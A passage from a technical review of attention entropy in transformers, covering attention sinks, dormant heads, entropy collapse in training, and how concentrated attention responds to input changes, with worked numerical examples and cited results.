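Not all sink heads are idle. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) studied models that process several kinds of input, such as text and sound. Removing some sink heads improved the models, while removing others with similar weight on sinks made them worse. The sinks' value vectors were small overall but not in every dimension, so they could still carry information. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that many of the heads with the largest effect on the correct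 prediction behaved like sinks, especially early in training. A head with high weight on a sink is probably idle, but only removing it can confirm this.

Removing the sink token disrupts a model more than removing a sink head does. Barbero and colleagues trained small models in which the opening marker always came first. When they left the marker out at test time, the sinks disappeared and the prediction error rose from 2.69 to 7.56. Xiao and colleagues explain that removing the sink takes away a large part of the sum that softmax divides by. If the sink had 0.9 of the weight, every other token's weight becomes ten times larger. Heads whose output had been close to zero then produce large outputs, whereas removing one of these heads only changes a small output to zero.

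### What sinks are for

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* argues, as Xiao and colleagues did, that sinks absorb surplus attention. To test this, the researchers trained small models in which every head had an extra learned key whose value was fixed at zero, so attending to it added nothing to the output. The share of heads with a sink on the first token (an average weight above 0.3) fell from 18% to zero, while 73% of heads had one on the extra key. The prediction error barely changed, from 3.73 to 3.72. When the researchers gave the extra key a large fixed value instead, the sink moved back to the first token. Surplus attention evidently went where it added as little as possible to the output.

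The researchers also replaced softmax with a sigmoid function, which sets each weight separately, without making them sum to one. Sinks almost vanished, and the prediction error was 3.70. When they rescaled the sigmoid weights to sum to one, 30% of heads had sinks again. This is good evidence that making the weights sum to one causes sinks, at least in part. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) adds that sinks form when a head has room to keep the sink's key geometrically separate from the others, so heads with longer key vectors form them more readily.

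Barbero and colleagues explain why switching heads off could be useful. Each attention layer mixes information between tokens, and too much mixing makes their representations hard to tell apart. They derive an upper bound on how far a small change to one token can affect another token's final representation. The bound is a sum over all paths through the layers from one token to the other, and each path contributes the product of its attention weights. If every weight on a three-step path falls from 0.5 to 0.1 because more attention goes to a sink, the path's contribution falls from 0.125 to 0.001. But the bound treats the attention weights as fixed, so it leaves out any effect of the change on the weights.

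On this account, models should develop more sinks when they are larger or learn from longer texts. Barbero and colleagues trained models on the same number of tokens but with different text lengths. Sinks were almost absent at 128 tokens and became much more common at greater lengths. The evidence on model size is more mixed. Sinks increased with size in Llama 3.1, but *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* compared five model families and found a clear increase only in Pythia. It used a lower threshold for counting a head as a sink, and over 90% of the heads in some Llama models passed it, so there was little room for an increase.

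In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) study when a head switches off. They trained a one-layer model on an artificial language in which the current character usually determines the probabilities for the next one. But after any of three "trigger" characters, the text repeats the character that came before the trigger. The model's single head attended to the preceding character at a trigger and to the opening marker everywhere else. The rest of the network predicted the ordinary transitions, so the head was needed only at triggers.

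Guo and colleagues found similar behaviour in a head in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B. It was active on code from GitHub and dormant on Wikipedia articles, where removing its output did not change the prediction error. Whether a head is dormant can therefore depend on the kind of text, so an entropy score measured on one collection may not reflect what the head does on another.

These accounts are largely compatible. A head may need to switch off because its function applies only to some tokens, and a sink lets it do so when its weights have to sum to one. Less mixing could be a further benefit. Sinks themselves may not be necessary. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, argue that they can arise simply from how softmax models learn. At one billion parameters, the sigmoid model in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*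 had almost no sinks and an error of 3.10, compared with 3.07 for softmax. But a sigmoid head can set all its weights close to zero, so that model may still have needed idle heads and had an easier way to get them.

### Rigid and dynamic heads

*From Rigid to Dynamic* (June 2026) counts a head as rigid if its entropy does not exceed 10⁻⁵ at any point in the text, and as dynamic otherwise. This limit is so strict that a rigid head always puts less than a millionth of its attention weight outside the top entry in each row.

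Computing the entropy of each token's attention row would take too long for texts of over 100,000 tokens, so the method divides the text into segments and summarises each one by the largest and smallest values in every dimension of its queries and keys. It then computes attention between these summaries and measures the entropy of that attention. The extreme values may produce larger logits than any real token does, which would exaggerate how concentrated the heads are. The summaries also hide differences within a segment. A head that always attends to the first token and one that always attends to the previous token could both be rigid.

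In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same head could be rigid on one text and dynamic on another. This fits the switching that Guo and colleagues describe, although *From Rigid to Dynamic* does not test whether its rigid heads are idle. The paper uses the distinction to save computation. Rigid heads attend to a small, fixed number of text blocks, while dynamic heads attend to more when their entropy changes sharply between segments. Llama's average score on a set of long-text tasks was 48.91 with this method and 48.94 with full attention, so the entropy of the summaries seems to be a workable guide to how much text each head has to attend to.

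### Different responses to the same edit

Low-entropy heads have different functions, so they should respond differently to the same change in input. The conjecture that they are fragile treats them as one group. Consider the text "Yesterday Anna Keller phoned. Later that day Anna", with each word as one token. At the final "Anna", a previous-token head attends to "day", an induction head attends to "Keller", and an idle head attends to "Yesterday". All three attention rows could have the same entropy. The table shows how each edit should directly affect them.

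| Edit | Previous-token head | Induction head | Idle head |
|---|---|---|---|
| "day" becomes "week" | Same position, different content | Little change | Little change |
| "Keller" becomes "Novak" | Little change | Same position, different content | Little change |
| The first "Anna" becomes "Maria" | Little change | No match, so the weight moves | Little change |

These are idealised cases. In a real model, earlier layers carry information about an edit to later tokens, so a head deep in the network may respond to a change far from the token it attends to. An edit can also activate an idle head. For example, the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B is usually idle but would probably respond to a stray apostrophe.

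Replacing the first "Anna" disrupts the induction head the most, because it removes the match that led the head to "Keller". The head may then attend to the first token instead and stop copying the name, while its entropy stays low.

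## How training concentrates attention, and why very low entropy accompanies unstable training

The belief that low attention entropy means instability comes from research on training. In *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) recorded attention entropy while transformers trained. Sharp falls in entropy coincided with instability in the loss (the measure of error that training reduces). In mild cases the loss oscillated, and in the worst cases it diverged, meaning that it grew and did not recover. They called near-zero attention entropy "entropy collapse". Choi and colleagues had this work in mind when they suggested that concentrated heads in a finished model might be fragile.

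### What happens when entropy collapses

Zhai and colleagues' main example is a vision transformer trained to classify images. In a carefully tuned run, attention entropy dipped just as the loss began to oscillate. When they doubled the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, entropy fell to nearly zero and training diverged. They also saw low entropy and unstable training occur together in translation and speech recognition.

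To test whether low entropy could cause unstable training, they divided all logits by a temperature, which is normally 1. At epoch 10 of a 100-epoch run (an epoch is one pass through the training data), they lowered the temperature to 0.1, making every logit ten times larger. This was during warm-up, when the learning rate is still rising. Entropy in the first layer fell to almost zero and training became unstable. The same change at epoch 50 lowered entropy less, and the model recovered, though it ended up less accurate than a model trained without the change. At epoch 10, training became unstable at temperatures below 0.15 but not above 0.16.

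They attribute the difference to sharpness, a measure of how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights change. If the loss is too sharp for the learning rate, each update overshoots and the errors grow. For the optimiser in this experiment, the sharpness threshold is 38 divided by the learning rate. Only the early interventions pushed sharpness above it.

This experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it does not isolate the effect of entropy. Lowering the temperature also makes the logits ten times more responsive to any change in the query and key weights, which could cause instability by itself. Zhai and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear whether entropy collapse causes unstable training.

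### A floor under the entropy

They also proved how low entropy can go for weights of a given size. The relevant size is the spectral norm of a matrix, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Let σ be the spectral norm of the key and query matrices' product, multiplied by that of XXᵀ, where the rows of X are the token vectors. For a row over T tokens, with m = σ√(T/(T − 1)), the entropy satisfies

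H ≥ ln(1 + (T − 1)e⁻ᵐ) + m(T − 1)e⁻ᵐ / (1 + (T − 1)e⁻ᵐ).

The right-hand side is the entropy of a row in which one token leads by a margin of m and all the others tie. Some inputs and weights reach this floor exactly, so nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions. With 100 tokens, it falls quickly:

| σ | Lowest possible entropy (nats) | Effective number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.61 | 100 |
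| 5 | 2.48 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.047 | 1.05 |
| 15 | 0.0005 | 1.00 |

Large query and key weights therefore make very low entropy possible but do not guarantee it. If all the keys were identical, the logits in each row would be equal, and entropy would be at its maximum however large the weights were.

Low entropy requires large differences between logits. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Less Is More*, show that if one of N tokens has an attention weight of at least 1 − ε, the highest and lowest logits must differ by at least ln((N − 1)(1 − ε)/ε). For one of 1,000 tokens to have a weight of 0.9, the difference must be at least 9.1.

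### Controlling the weights

Zhai and colleagues' remedy, σReparam, replaces each weight matrix W with γW/‖W‖, where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm of W and γ is a learned number that starts at 1. The new matrix has spectral norm γ, which training can change gradually. Zhai and colleagues argue that without σReparam, common optimisers make updates whose spectral norm grows with the width of the matrix, so the norms of large matrices can grow quickly.

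They tried eight combinations of learning rate, batch size and warm-up on a vision transformer, and seven diverged. With σReparam, all eight converged, at an average accuracy of 81.4%, even without the normalisation layers that such models usually need. In translation, they trained each design three times:

| Layers in encoder and decoder | Diverged without σReparam | Diverged with σReparam |
|---|---|---|
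| 18 + 18, standard design | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 50 + 50, standard design | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 100 + 100, standard design | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 100 + 100, DeepNorm | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

DeepNorm is an existing method for stabilising very deep models. Its one successful run at 100 layers scored 29.2 BLEU on the test set. Adding σReparam made training more stable, but the average score was lower, at 28.0.

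These results show that controlling the size of the weights can stabilise training. They are weaker evidence about the role of entropy, because σReparam constrained every linear layer in the vision models, including many that have nothing to do with attention weights. Attention also became more concentrated in the stable σReparam runs, where entropy declined steadily, though more smoothly and from a higher level.

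### Logit variance

Later work often treats low entropy as a warning sign. For example, *Entropy-Guided Attention for Private LLMs* (2025) removes normalisation and some nonlinear functions from language models, finds near-zero entropy in the deeper layers, and calls this a key indicator of unstable training.

In *Variance Sensitivity Induces Attention Entropy Collapse in Transformers*, Hong and Lee (2025) trace the collapse to softmax. They drew random logits for 200 tokens and compared softmax with a ReLU kernel, which sets negative entries in the queries and keys to zero, takes their dot products, and divides each product by their sum, without exponentiating. The maximum entropy for 200 tokens is 5.3.

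| Standard deviation of the logits | Entropy with softmax | Entropy with ReLU kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 0.012 | 5.0 |

Each figure comes from a single random query, so the exact values depend partly on chance, but the trend does not. Hong and Lee show that for N independent logits with a small variance σ², the expected entropy under softmax is about ln N − (N − 1)σ²/(2N), and that it keeps falling as the variance grows. With the ReLU kernel, making every query and key ten times longer multiplies all the dot products by 100, but normalization cancels this factor.

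Hong and Lee also tested QK-LayerNorm, which normalises queries and keys before taking their dot product but keeps softmax. This controls the variance only if the learned scale factors applied afterwards stay small. When they left these factors unrestricted, the variance grew again in some layers and entropy fell.

When a LLaMA-style model with a billion parameters was trained with softmax on about two billion tokens, attention entropy fell progressively while the gradients grew, and the final loss was higher than with either alternative to softmax. A comparison of softmax with the ReLU kernel in GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, showed a similar pattern. Entropy also collapsed in a tiny model made of only five attention layers, so the other usual transformer components are not necessary for the collapse.

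In the tiny model, they measured how much the final loss depended on the learning rate. For learning rates from 0.00001 to 10, they averaged how far the final loss was above the best achievable loss, so a lower score means that training is less sensitive to the learning rate.

| Attention method | Sensitivity to learning rate |
|---|---|
| Softmax | 2.30 |
| Softmax with σReparam | 2.18 |
| Sigmoid kernel | 1.97 |
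| ELU+1 kernel | 1.95 |
| QK-LayerNorm | 1.14 |
| ReLU kernel | 1.03 |

σReparam hardly helped here, and entropy still collapsed. This is a much less favourable result than Zhai and colleagues reported, although the model was very small and had no other layers to constrain. The sigmoid and ELU+1 kernels, which replace ReLU with other functions, are also awkward for the theory. Both kept entropy high in the training runs that Hong and Lee plot, yet their scores are closer to softmax's than to the ReLU kernel's. High entropy was evidently not enough to make training tolerant of different learning rates.

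### Low entropy without unstable training

Some models train normally with entropy close to zero. *Taming Transformer Without Using Learning Rate Warmup* (Qi, He and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of collapse, both with near-zero entropy. In the benign kind, each token attends almost entirely to itself, so the attention matrix is close to the identity matrix and the layer acts as an ordinary linear map. In the malignant kind, the attention matrix is low-rank, for example because most tokens attend to the same few positions, and training usually crashes.

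In a vision transformer that crashed, the spectral norm of the query-key product rose suddenly to about 200,000, and nearly all of the product's strength was in fewer than ten directions. In successful runs, the norm settled at a moderate value and the strength was spread over more directions. Qi and colleagues therefore reduce the learning rate whenever an update is large relative to the weights it changes. Their vision transformer reached 80.6% accuracy without warm-up, while the usual method reached 80.2% with warm-up and crashed without it.

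They disagree with Zhai and colleagues, who say the attention matrix remains high-rank during entropy collapse. The two groups may have observed different failures. Either way, average entropy cannot distinguish the benign case from the malignant one.

Large language models are further evidence that low entropy and successful training can coexist, since most heads in the larger Llama models attend mainly to the opening marker. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) reports that some layers of ordinary transformers have low entropy, and that some layers still had low entropy when a modified form of attention improved performance.

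When attention sharpens may matter more than how low its entropy gets. Zhu and colleagues argue that the upper layers of a language model can settle on sharp attention patterns before the lower layers have learned stable features. In a 270-million-parameter model, they cut the learning rate of the upper layers' query and key matrices to a quarter of its usual value early in training and changed nothing else. Average perplexity over three runs fell from 26.8 to 26.3, and the model needed 13% fewer tokens to reach the ordinary model's final loss.

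The slowed model also depended less on these matrices. Disabling the upper layers' queries and keys at the end of training raised its perplexity by 17, compared with 146 in the ordinary model. When Zhu and colleagues kept entropy above a minimum instead of slowing the matrices, the improvement was small, so low entropy was mostly a symptom of premature learning. The problem almost disappeared in a LLaMA-style model with a different kind of feed-forward layer, where slowing the same matrices improved perplexity by only 0.02.

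Diffuse attention can accompany instability too. Li and colleagues trained reasoning models with reinforcement learning and linked fragile training to tokens whose attention is spread over many positions. Updates based only on these tokens aligned poorly with updates based on all tokens, and training on them alone was prone to collapse. This result is about which tokens to train on, but it is another case in which instability was not linked to low entropy.

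### Why training favours a single token

Training can concentrate attention even when the task doesn't require it. Varre and colleagues study a simplified head whose output is Vs, where V is a matrix of values and s is the softmax of a vector of logits a. Training adjusts V and a directly, and the loss depends only on the product Vs, so many solutions are equally good. To produce an output of 6, for example, the head could average two values of 6 or take all of its output from one.

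They use gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. The loss is logistic: it falls as the output points further along a fixed target direction, and it approaches zero without ever reaching it. Let uᵢ be the extent to which the value of token i points along the target, which they compare to fitness in evolutionary theory. If the target has length 1, the rates of change are

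daᵢ/dt = γsᵢ(uᵢ − ū) and duᵢ/dt = γsᵢ,

where ū is the average fitness, weighted by s, and γ is a positive number that shrinks as the loss does. A token's logit rises if its fitness is above average and falls if it is below. Its fitness, in turn, grows in proportion to its weight.

Suppose two tokens each have a weight of 0.5, with fitnesses of 3 and 1. The average is 2, so the first logit rises at a rate of 0.5γ and the second falls at the same rate. The first token now has more weight, its value improves faster, and its lead grows. The "fitness minus average" term comes from the softmax Jacobian, the matrix that describes how the weights respond to small changes in the logits.

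The theorem assumes that all logits start equal and that no two tokens start with the same fitness. The order of the tokens then never changes, the gaps in fitness widen, and the weight on the leading token approaches 1. The approach can be very slow. The bound on the other tokens' weights depends on the total of γ over time, which grows only like the logarithm of training time, so squaring the training time roughly doubles that total.

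Under squared loss, the output approaches a definite target, and γ shrinks exponentially as it does. The total of γ is therefore finite, so the weights become more uneven but generally do not concentrate entirely on a single token. This result assumes that the values start at zero and the weights start unequal. Problems that take longer to fit produce more concentrated weights. Concentration was also weaker when the target was a probability distribution than under logistic loss. Language models often face several plausible next words, so the one-token limit probably overstates how concentrated their attention becomes.

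Attention sinks fit this account. If every position needs the same output, every row follows the same dynamics and concentrates on the same token, even though spreading attention evenly would work just as well. Attention concentrates on whichever token starts with the highest fitness, but the theorem does not explain why this should be the first token. The reason may be that every later token can attend to the first, as Xiao and colleagues observed.

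Varre and colleagues also trained two-layer transformers to repeat a pair of tokens that had appeared earlier among random ones. Attention functions whose weights are positive and sum to one generally produced more sink heads than other functions. But when the loss covered only the final prediction, so that handling the random positions well did not lower it, sinks almost vanished with every function. This suggests that sinks also depend on which predictions the loss covers.

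For a test at a realistic scale, they compared two language models with 7 billion parameters, one using softmax and the other a sigmoid without normalisation, with matched settings and computing budgets. On 1,000 text samples of up to 256 tokens, they calculated the average share of each head's total weight that fell on its top token. The share was clearly higher with softmax. This agrees with the theory, since the dynamics lose their "average" term under a sigmoid. The comparison cannot rule out the other explanation, that sinks serve to switch heads off, because a sigmoid head can switch off without a sink.

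The theory is also limited because the logits in a real head cannot move independently. They all come from the same query and key matrices, and different training texts push those matrices in different directions.

### From training to a finished model

Training instability concerns changes to a model's weights over many steps, while sensitivity in use concerns changes to the input with the weights fixed. The norms of the query and key matrices link the two. A logit has the form xᵀBy, where x and y are the vectors of two tokens and B combines the query and key matrices. If an edit changes x by Δx, the logit changes by ΔxᵀBy, so doubling B doubles the effect of the same edit. Qi and colleagues derive the general form of this relationship. Large query-key norms are therefore a reason to expect larger changes in the logits, both in training and in use.

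But doubling B also doubles the margin between the top token and its rivals. An edit that moved a rival's logit by 1 against a margin of 3 would, after the doubling, move it by 2 against a margin of 6, so larger logit movements don't necessarily produce larger changes in the attention weights.

Hong and Lee's explanation of exploding gradients seems to support the fragility conjecture more directly. It relies on a known upper bound on how fast a layer's output can change with its input. One term in this bound is the Frobenius norm of the attention matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. For N tokens, the norm is 1 when attention is even and √N when each token attends to only one token. But this norm does not determine how far a change spreads. Suppose there are 100 tokens, each token's value is one number, and the attention weights stay fixed. The last column below gives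 the overall size of the change in the 100 outputs (the square root of the sum of squares) when one token's value changes by 1.

| Attention pattern | Row entropy | Frobenius norm | Change in the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token attends evenly to all | 4.61 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Every token attends to itself | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Every token attends to the first | 0 | 10 | 10 if the first token changes, otherwise 0 |

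The second pattern is Qi and colleagues' benign collapse, and the third is an extreme form of their malignant collapse. An edit affects the two differently, even though they have the same entropy and Frobenius norm. In a trained model, the third pattern is often harmless as well, because the first token is usually a fixed marker with a small value vector.

Other parts of the training argument do not apply to a finished model. Sharpness describes how the loss responds to changes in the weights, and its threshold depends on the learning rate, which exists only during training. A bad update also affects the next gradient, so errors can build up over thousands of steps. Zhai and colleagues compared different runs and different moments within a run, whereas the fragility conjecture is about differences between heads within one model that trained successfully.

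Varre and colleagues' result suggests a different concern. If optimisation itself is partly responsible for low entropy, a head may rely on one token even when others carry the same information. In a small classifier where any token was enough to identify the right answer, Varre and colleagues could easily reverse the prediction by swapping only the token with the most attention.

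## How a small input change moves the attention weights

A head's output is a weighted sum of values, so a change to the input can reach the output by two routes: it can move the weights, or it can change the values that they multiply. If the weights change by Δpⱼ and the values by Δvⱼ, the output changes by

Σⱼ Δpⱼvⱼ + Σⱼ pⱼΔvⱼ + Σⱼ ΔpⱼΔvⱼ.

The last sum is negligible for a small change because it multiplies two small quantities. Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, calls the first sum the attention-weight pathway and the second the value pathway. The argument that a large lead protects a concentrated head applies only to the attention-weight pathway.

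The weights depend on the edited token in two ways, which *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2024) separates in its formula for the derivative. The edit changes the token's key, which shifts one logit in the row of every token that can attend to it. It also changes the token's query, which can shift every logit in the token's own row. In deeper layers, the edit has usually spread to other tokens, so many logits may shift at once.

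### The softmax Jacobian

The response of the weights to the logits follows from the logarithm of the softmax formula, ln pⱼ = sⱼ − ln Σₖ exp(sₖ). If the logit sₖ rises slightly, the first term rises only when j = k, and the second term rises at the rate pₖ. Multiplying by pⱼ turns the change in ln pⱼ into a change in pⱼ:

∂pⱼ/∂sₖ = pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) if j = k, and −pⱼpₖ otherwise.

These slopes form the softmax Jacobian, diag(p) − ppᵀ. Each column sums to zero, because any weight one token gains must come from the others.

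In "The dog chased it", a small rise in the logit of "chased" lowers the weight on "dog" at a rate of 0.016 per point in the concentrated row and 0.075 in the flattened one. The effect on the output also depends on the values. When the logit of token k rises, the output changes at the rate pₖ(vₖ − o), where o is the current output. In the concentrated row, "dog" has nearly all the weight, but its value of 10 is close to the output of 9.2, so raising its logit increases the output by only about 0.7 per point. In the flattened row, the increase is about 2.6 per point.

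A change in the query changes all the logits in the row at once. *Echo* (2026) derives the exact derivative of a head's output with respect to its query, which is VᵀSK/√d, where S is the softmax Jacobian and the rows of K and V are the keys and values. The product VᵀSK is the covariance between values and keys, with each token weighted by its attention weight. When one token has all the weight, the covariance is zero because only that token counts, so a slight change in the query has no effect on the output.

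### Which rows respond most

Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, bound the largest singular value of the softmax Jacobian. This is the greatest possible change in the weights for a small change in the logits of a given size, where size means ordinary Euclidean length. If p₁ and p₂ are the two largest weights in the row, it is at most

p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂).

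The bound reaches its maximum of 1/2 when two tokens each have half the weight. It is close to zero when one token has almost all the weight or when many tokens share it evenly. The same theorem gives a lower limit of p₂, the second-largest weight, so if that weight is 0.3, the value is at least 0.3.

Rows A and B both have an entropy of 0.69 nats, but row A can respond more than five times as strongly. Row A, an even two-way split, reaches the highest possible value, 0.5. Row B's two largest weights are 0.9 and 0.0025, so its bound is 0.9 × 0.1025, or about 0.092, which row B attains. A row spread evenly over eleven tokens has almost the same value as row B (0.091), but its entropy is 2.4 nats.

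Emadi measures the same matrix in another way and reaches a different conclusion about diffuse rows. He lets every logit move by up to the same small amount and adds up the absolute changes in all the weights. The largest possible total, per unit of logit change, is exactly

θ(p) = 4 × the largest value of p(S)(1 − p(S)),

where S can be any group of tokens and p(S) is the group's combined weight. The factor θ is 1 whenever the tokens can form two groups of equal weight, and it is 0 only when one token has all the weight.

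| Attention row | Entropy (nats) | Yudin and colleagues' bound | Emadi's θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weight on one token | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "it", concentrated | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Row B | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Row A | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| "it", flattened | 1.29 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| Even over 10 tokens | 2.30 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Even over 100 tokens | 4.61 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The two columns differ on the last two rows because they use different measures of the size of a change. If half the logits rise by 0.01 and the other half fall by 0.01 in the row that is even over 100 tokens, the absolute changes in the weights add up to 0.01, the most that logit changes of this size could produce in any row. But each weight changes by only 0.0001, so the Euclidean length of the weight change is 0.001, compared with 0.1 for the logit change.

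Which measure is more useful depends on the edit. Changing one key changes one logit in a row. In a uniform row of 100 tokens, the resulting absolute changes in the weights add up to only about 0.02 per unit change in that logit. Changing the query, or adding noise to the whole input, can change every logit in the row. A diffuse row is therefore stable when one logit changes, but not necessarily when many change in a coordinated way. A row dominated by one token barely responds on either measure.

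The row has to be very concentrated before θ falls much. Emadi proves that θ is at least 1 − p₁², so it is at least 0.75 when the top token has half the weight. At a top weight of 0.9, θ is 0.36, and at 0.99 it is 0.04. He also followed three models with 774 million parameters through early training on web text. Their normalised entropy fell from 0.987 to 0.726, and the average top weight in a row rose from 0.010 to 0.174. Yet at least half the rows he sampled in each layer stayed close to maximum sensitivity at every checkpoint. Only a minority, in which one token dominated, were clearly less sensitive. Fully trained language models may have many more such rows, since most heads in the larger Llama models attend mainly to the opening marker.

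### From the logits back to the input

The softmax Jacobian starts from a change in the logits, but an edit changes token vectors. Yudin and colleagues extend their bound to the whole head. If J is the derivative of the head's output with respect to its entire input, then

‖J‖ ≤ ‖W‖ × (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖ × maxᵢ‖Mᵢ‖).

Each ‖·‖ is a spectral norm. X holds the token vectors, W is the value matrix, and P holds all the attention rows. A is the product of the query and key matrices divided by √d, and Mᵢ is the softmax Jacobian of row i. The term with ‖P‖ accounts for the effect of the input change through the values, and the rest accounts for its effect through the attention weights.

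The bound takes the maximum over rows, so one evenly divided row makes it large even if every other row has an entropy near zero. That row would barely change the head's average entropy. The bound also multiplies the softmax Jacobian by ‖A‖. Zhai and colleagues proved that very low entropy is possible only when the query and key weights are large enough for the inputs, so a concentrated head may have a small softmax Jacobian but a large ‖A‖. Their product can then be larger or smaller than in a diffuse head.

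Yudin and colleagues tested the bounds on ViT-L, a large vision transformer, with ImageNet images. Their formula for the softmax Jacobian overestimated the true value by 3.5% on average. An earlier formula, 2p₁(1 − p₁), overestimated it by 85%, and p₁ alone overestimated it by about 2,000%, because p₁ is close to 1 in the rows where the true value is close to 0. They checked the bound for the whole head on 5,000 images, and it was also clearly tighter than two earlier bounds that use only the sizes of the inputs and weight matrices.

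This is good evidence that the shape of the attention rows affects how much a head can respond. It doesn't show that heads with lower entropy respond less, because Yudin and colleagues compared bounds with one another and did not rank heads by entropy. They do suggest that strong concentration is stabilising, and they built a training penalty from the bound.

### Margin and logit scale

A row with only two tokens shows how the size of the logits and the softmax Jacobian work against each other. Let m be the gap between the two tokens' scores before scaling, and let β be the scale that multiplies both scores, so the margin is βm. The weight on the leading token is

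p = σ(βm) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βm)),

and it responds to a small change in the gap with a slope of βp(1 − p). The factor β magnifies the change, and the factor p(1 − p), which comes from the softmax Jacobian, suppresses it.

| Gap m | Scale β | Top weight | Entropy (nats) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.525 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.731 | 0.58 | 1.97 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
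| 1 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0005 | 0.00045 |

Raising β from 1 to 10 lowers the entropy whether the gap is 0.1 or 1, but it makes the head about 8 times more sensitive at a gap of 0.1 and about 430 times less sensitive at a gap of 1. The effect on sensitivity reverses at a gap of about 0.37.

For any fixed gap, the slope is steepest when the scale gives the leading token a weight of about 0.82, which in a two-token row is an entropy of 0.47. Concentrating a head's attention by enlarging its logits makes the head more sensitive up to that point and less sensitive beyond it. The peak is at a higher weight than in Yudin and colleagues' bound, which peaks at an even split, because their bound treats the change in the logits as fixed, whereas here a larger scale also magnifies that change.

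Two rows with identical attention weights can differ in how sensitive they are to input changes. With a scale of β = 1 and a gap of m = 3, the top weight is 0.95 and the slope is 0.045. With β = 10 and m = 0.3, the weights and the entropy are exactly the same, but the slope is 0.45. Entropy depends only on the product βm, so it doesn't distinguish a head with a wide gap from one with a narrow gap and a proportionally larger scale.

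*Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (2025) reports a GPT-2 measurement that appears to favour the fragility conjecture. It divides the logits by a temperature T, which is the same as setting β to 1/T, adds a perturbation to them, and records the largest response among all 144 heads. That maximum fell roughly as 1/T, so sharper attention was more sensitive. But the maximum reflects only the worst case, which is likely to be a row whose top tokens are nearly tied. In a two-token tie the slope is β/4, which also falls as 1/T. A typical concentrated row could become less sensitive as the temperature falls, even while the maximum over all heads rises.

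These slopes describe very small changes. A larger change can close the gap, and concentration then makes the outcome worse. The table starts from a gap of 1 and shows how much weight remains on the original leader as an edit reduces the gap.

| Reduction in the gap | Weight with β = 1 | Weight with β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.38 | 0.01 |

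The sharper head loses less weight until the edit has removed about 86% of the gap. After that it loses far more, and its attention soon moves almost entirely to the other token. Its entropy is nearly zero before and after the switch. The edit needed to cause the switch depends only on m, so it is the same at both scales. Increasing the scale therefore concentrates attention without protecting against a switch, whereas widening the gap does both.

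A guarantee of robustness therefore has to show that the gap remains. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) uses this idea to build attention-based classifiers that are certain to withstand any change up to a stated size. For softmax attention, the paper shows first that no allowed change can alter the order of the scores, and then that the output cannot move far enough to change the predicted class. How far each score can move depends on the size of the query-key matrix, the lengths of the token vectors and the size of the change, but not on the entropy of the row.

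### No limit that holds for every input

A Lipschitz constant is a number K such that the output never changes by more than K times the change in the input. Softmax has one, since Yudin and colleagues' bound never exceeds 1/2. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2021) that ordinary dot-product attention has no Lipschitz constant if the token vectors can be arbitrarily large. Their proof relies on a row of attention weights with the highest possible entropy.

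Suppose each token is a single number that serves as its own query, key and value, and the querying token is 0. All its logits are then 0, so its attention is uniform. Kim and colleagues show that the slope of the querying token's output with respect to that token includes a term equal to the variance of all the tokens. With three tokens at 0, 1 and −1, the slope is 1. With tokens at 0, 10 and −10, it is 67. Moving the querying token from 0 to 0.1 in the second case changes the output from 0 to about 5.8, because the logits of the other two tokens change from 0 to 1 and −1. Scaling up the other tokens increases the slope without limit.

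Trained models avoid the extreme form of this problem because normalisation layers limit the size of the token vectors. For vectors of limited size, Castin and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz constant grows at most like √n, where n is the number of tokens. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) reviews several such local bounds. Castin and colleagues also measured the greatest local response of attention layers in BERT on passages of up to 100 tokens. It grew roughly like the fourth root of the length on ordinary text, so it about doubled when a passage was sixteen times longer, and like √n on inputs they designed to be difficult. In trained GPT-2, the growth was less regular and sometimes faster than √n, apparently because the size of the token vectors varied with the length of the text.

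They also prove a general version of the two-token result. Multiplying every token vector by R multiplies every logit by R², so R² acts like the scale β. If each row has a single highest logit, the other weights shrink exponentially as R grows, much faster than R² increases. In the limit, a small input change therefore affects the output only through the values, not through the attention weights. Exact ties are exceptions, but they have probability zero if the vectors are drawn from a continuous distribution. Castin and colleagues caution that this limit oversimplifies real attention, in which a row usually spreads its weight over more than one token.

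### The range of possible attention maps

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) argue in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* that low entropy makes attention less robust. They study attention maps as explanations, in which the weights are supposed to show which parts of an image a model relied on. Such an explanation is of little use if an imperceptible change to the image produces a completely different map.

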